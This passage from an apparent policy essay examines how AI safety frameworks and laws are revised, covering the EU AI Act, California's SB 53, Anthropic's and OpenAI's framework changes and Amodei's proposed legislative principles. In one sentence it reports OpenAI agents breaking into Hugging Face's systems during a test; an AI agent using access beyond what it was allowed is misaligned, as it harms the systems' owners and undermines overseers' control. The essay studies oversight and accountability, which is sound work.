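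The AI Act turned robustness from a voluntary property into a legal duty. The OECD principle stayed almost the same, but legislators postponed the legal duty for uses such as hiring by sixteen months before it took effect. Amending the Act took only about eight months, from the Commission's proposal to the new law's entry into force, whereas the original Act took more than three years. Late standards were part of the reason for the postponement, but nobody would have lobbied for it if robustness had remained voluntary.

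Authors can also weaken a property list before they publish it, and the revision history won't show the change. The EU's expert group gave up its "red lines" during drafting. Authors who need broad agreement tend to compromise while drafting, whereas a company can publish an ambitious policy first and weaken it later.

Procedure protects property lists, but mostly their wording. Once a property becomes expensive to comply with, it faces the same pressure as a threshold policy.

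### Remedies tested on past revisions

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to review its safety framework at least once a year. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't publish the required documents or doesn't follow its own framework. Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice similarly promise to record how and why they change their frameworks.

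A duty like California's would have made little difference to Anthropic's rewrite in February 2026. Anthropic published its reasons the same day, and they covered the pause commitment at length but didn't explain why it had removed nuclear weapons and hacking. The Californian law requires a justification of the modification but doesn't specify whether every deletion needs its own. Such a duty might have helped more in October 2024, when Anthropic widened its exception for rivals without listing the change, although the company could have argued that a change to a footnote wasn't material.

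Companies can also keep a legal compliance document separate from their better-known policy. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations, and OpenAI published an equivalent in May 2026. If only the compliance document counts under the law, a company can rewrite the better-known policy without any legal duty to justify the changes. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has already shown it will write one submission for the law and another "for real".

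Anthropic's outside reviewers see risk reports with almost no redactions and can publish their disagreements, subject to confidentiality. They do not review amendments to the policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers recent policy changes, including the July change to the AI research threshold. METR published its review of the automated research part of that report in November, four months after the new wording took effect.

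Criticism can do more when it arrives before a framework is revised. METR's objections to the previous risk report reached Anthropic before version 3.1, and that version's wording addressed one of them, though METR may not have been the reason. If reviewers had also seen the July draft, they could have asked what would cover a company that depends heavily on AI researchers while progress stays steady. A comment period of a few weeks would have been enough, and no obvious emergency required Anthropic to act faster.

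The OECD met its five-year review deadline, but it had already changed its definition of AI by then. Waiting for the deadline would have kept the old wording in force for about six months longer. A scheduled review date works best as a backstop for issuers who would otherwise do nothing.

OpenAI has promised to review its framework at least once a year, so a review was due by April 2026. Three months later, its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test for which the framework required few safeguards. A good review could have found this gap. OpenAI may have held one and decided to change nothing, but it published no new version, so outsiders can't tell. A duty to publish the result of each review, including a decision to change nothing, would be easy to meet and would have made OpenAI justify the gap before the accident.

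Legislators can put the goal in a law and leave the details to documents that are easier to change, but someone has to write those documents on time. This worked for the AI Act's definition of AI, where the Commission's guidelines replaced a list of techniques in the draft law. It failed for high-risk systems, where the standards came late. As a fallback, the Act lets the Commission write common specifications itself when standards are missing.

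Anthropic does something similar on a small scale. Its policy requires a Roadmap, whose goals can change. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the original wording and target date of each goal the company has completed or meaningfully changed. One goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of its bug bounty participants. Anthropic reported completing it on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Readers can check that the company didn't quietly make the goal easier, but they have to rely on Anthropic's own assessment that it met the goal.

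A law would have had the greatest effect on the pause commitment. Anthropic's board couldn't have removed a legal requirement and would have had less reason to want to, because it would also have applied to the company's American rivals.

### Amodei's principles for legislation

In a November 2026 essay, Amodei proposed five principles for laws on frontier AI. Developers would have to assess risks before they train or deploy powerful models, submit to testing and audits, and give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. The authorities could stop a company from training or deploying a model if its safety and security didn't match its capabilities.

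The last principle is close to Anthropic's old pause commitment, except that it would bind every frontier developer and a public authority would enforce it. This partly addresses GovAI's criticism in the spring that Anthropic's own logic required it to push harder for regulation.

Parts of the proposal allow for updates, mostly to make rules stricter. As Mynavi News describes it, the responsible agency could extend the waiting period. Federal law would set a minimum in most areas, and states could go further. Existing liability would continue, so a company that had complied with the law could still have to pay for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. This would help if the law became outdated, because courts can decide what counts as reasonable care for a kind of system that legislators had never seen.

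The length of the waiting period may stop being suitable as AI changes. The wait is meant to give people time to study a new model, so the right length depends on how quickly they can do that and how quickly AI could build a successor without the wait. Both speeds are changing. Anthropic is testing a voluntary 14-day version, about a sixth to a quarter as long as the proposed legal period.

Anthropic had addressed updating more directly in a legislative framework from June 2026. It proposed that a government agency review, at least once a year, the criteria for which developers the law covers, with input from industry, academia and civil society. The agency could also use its rulemaking powers to keep the implementation guidance current. That power would probably matter more than the annual review, since Anthropic rewrote its own threshold for AI research three times between February and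 July 2026.
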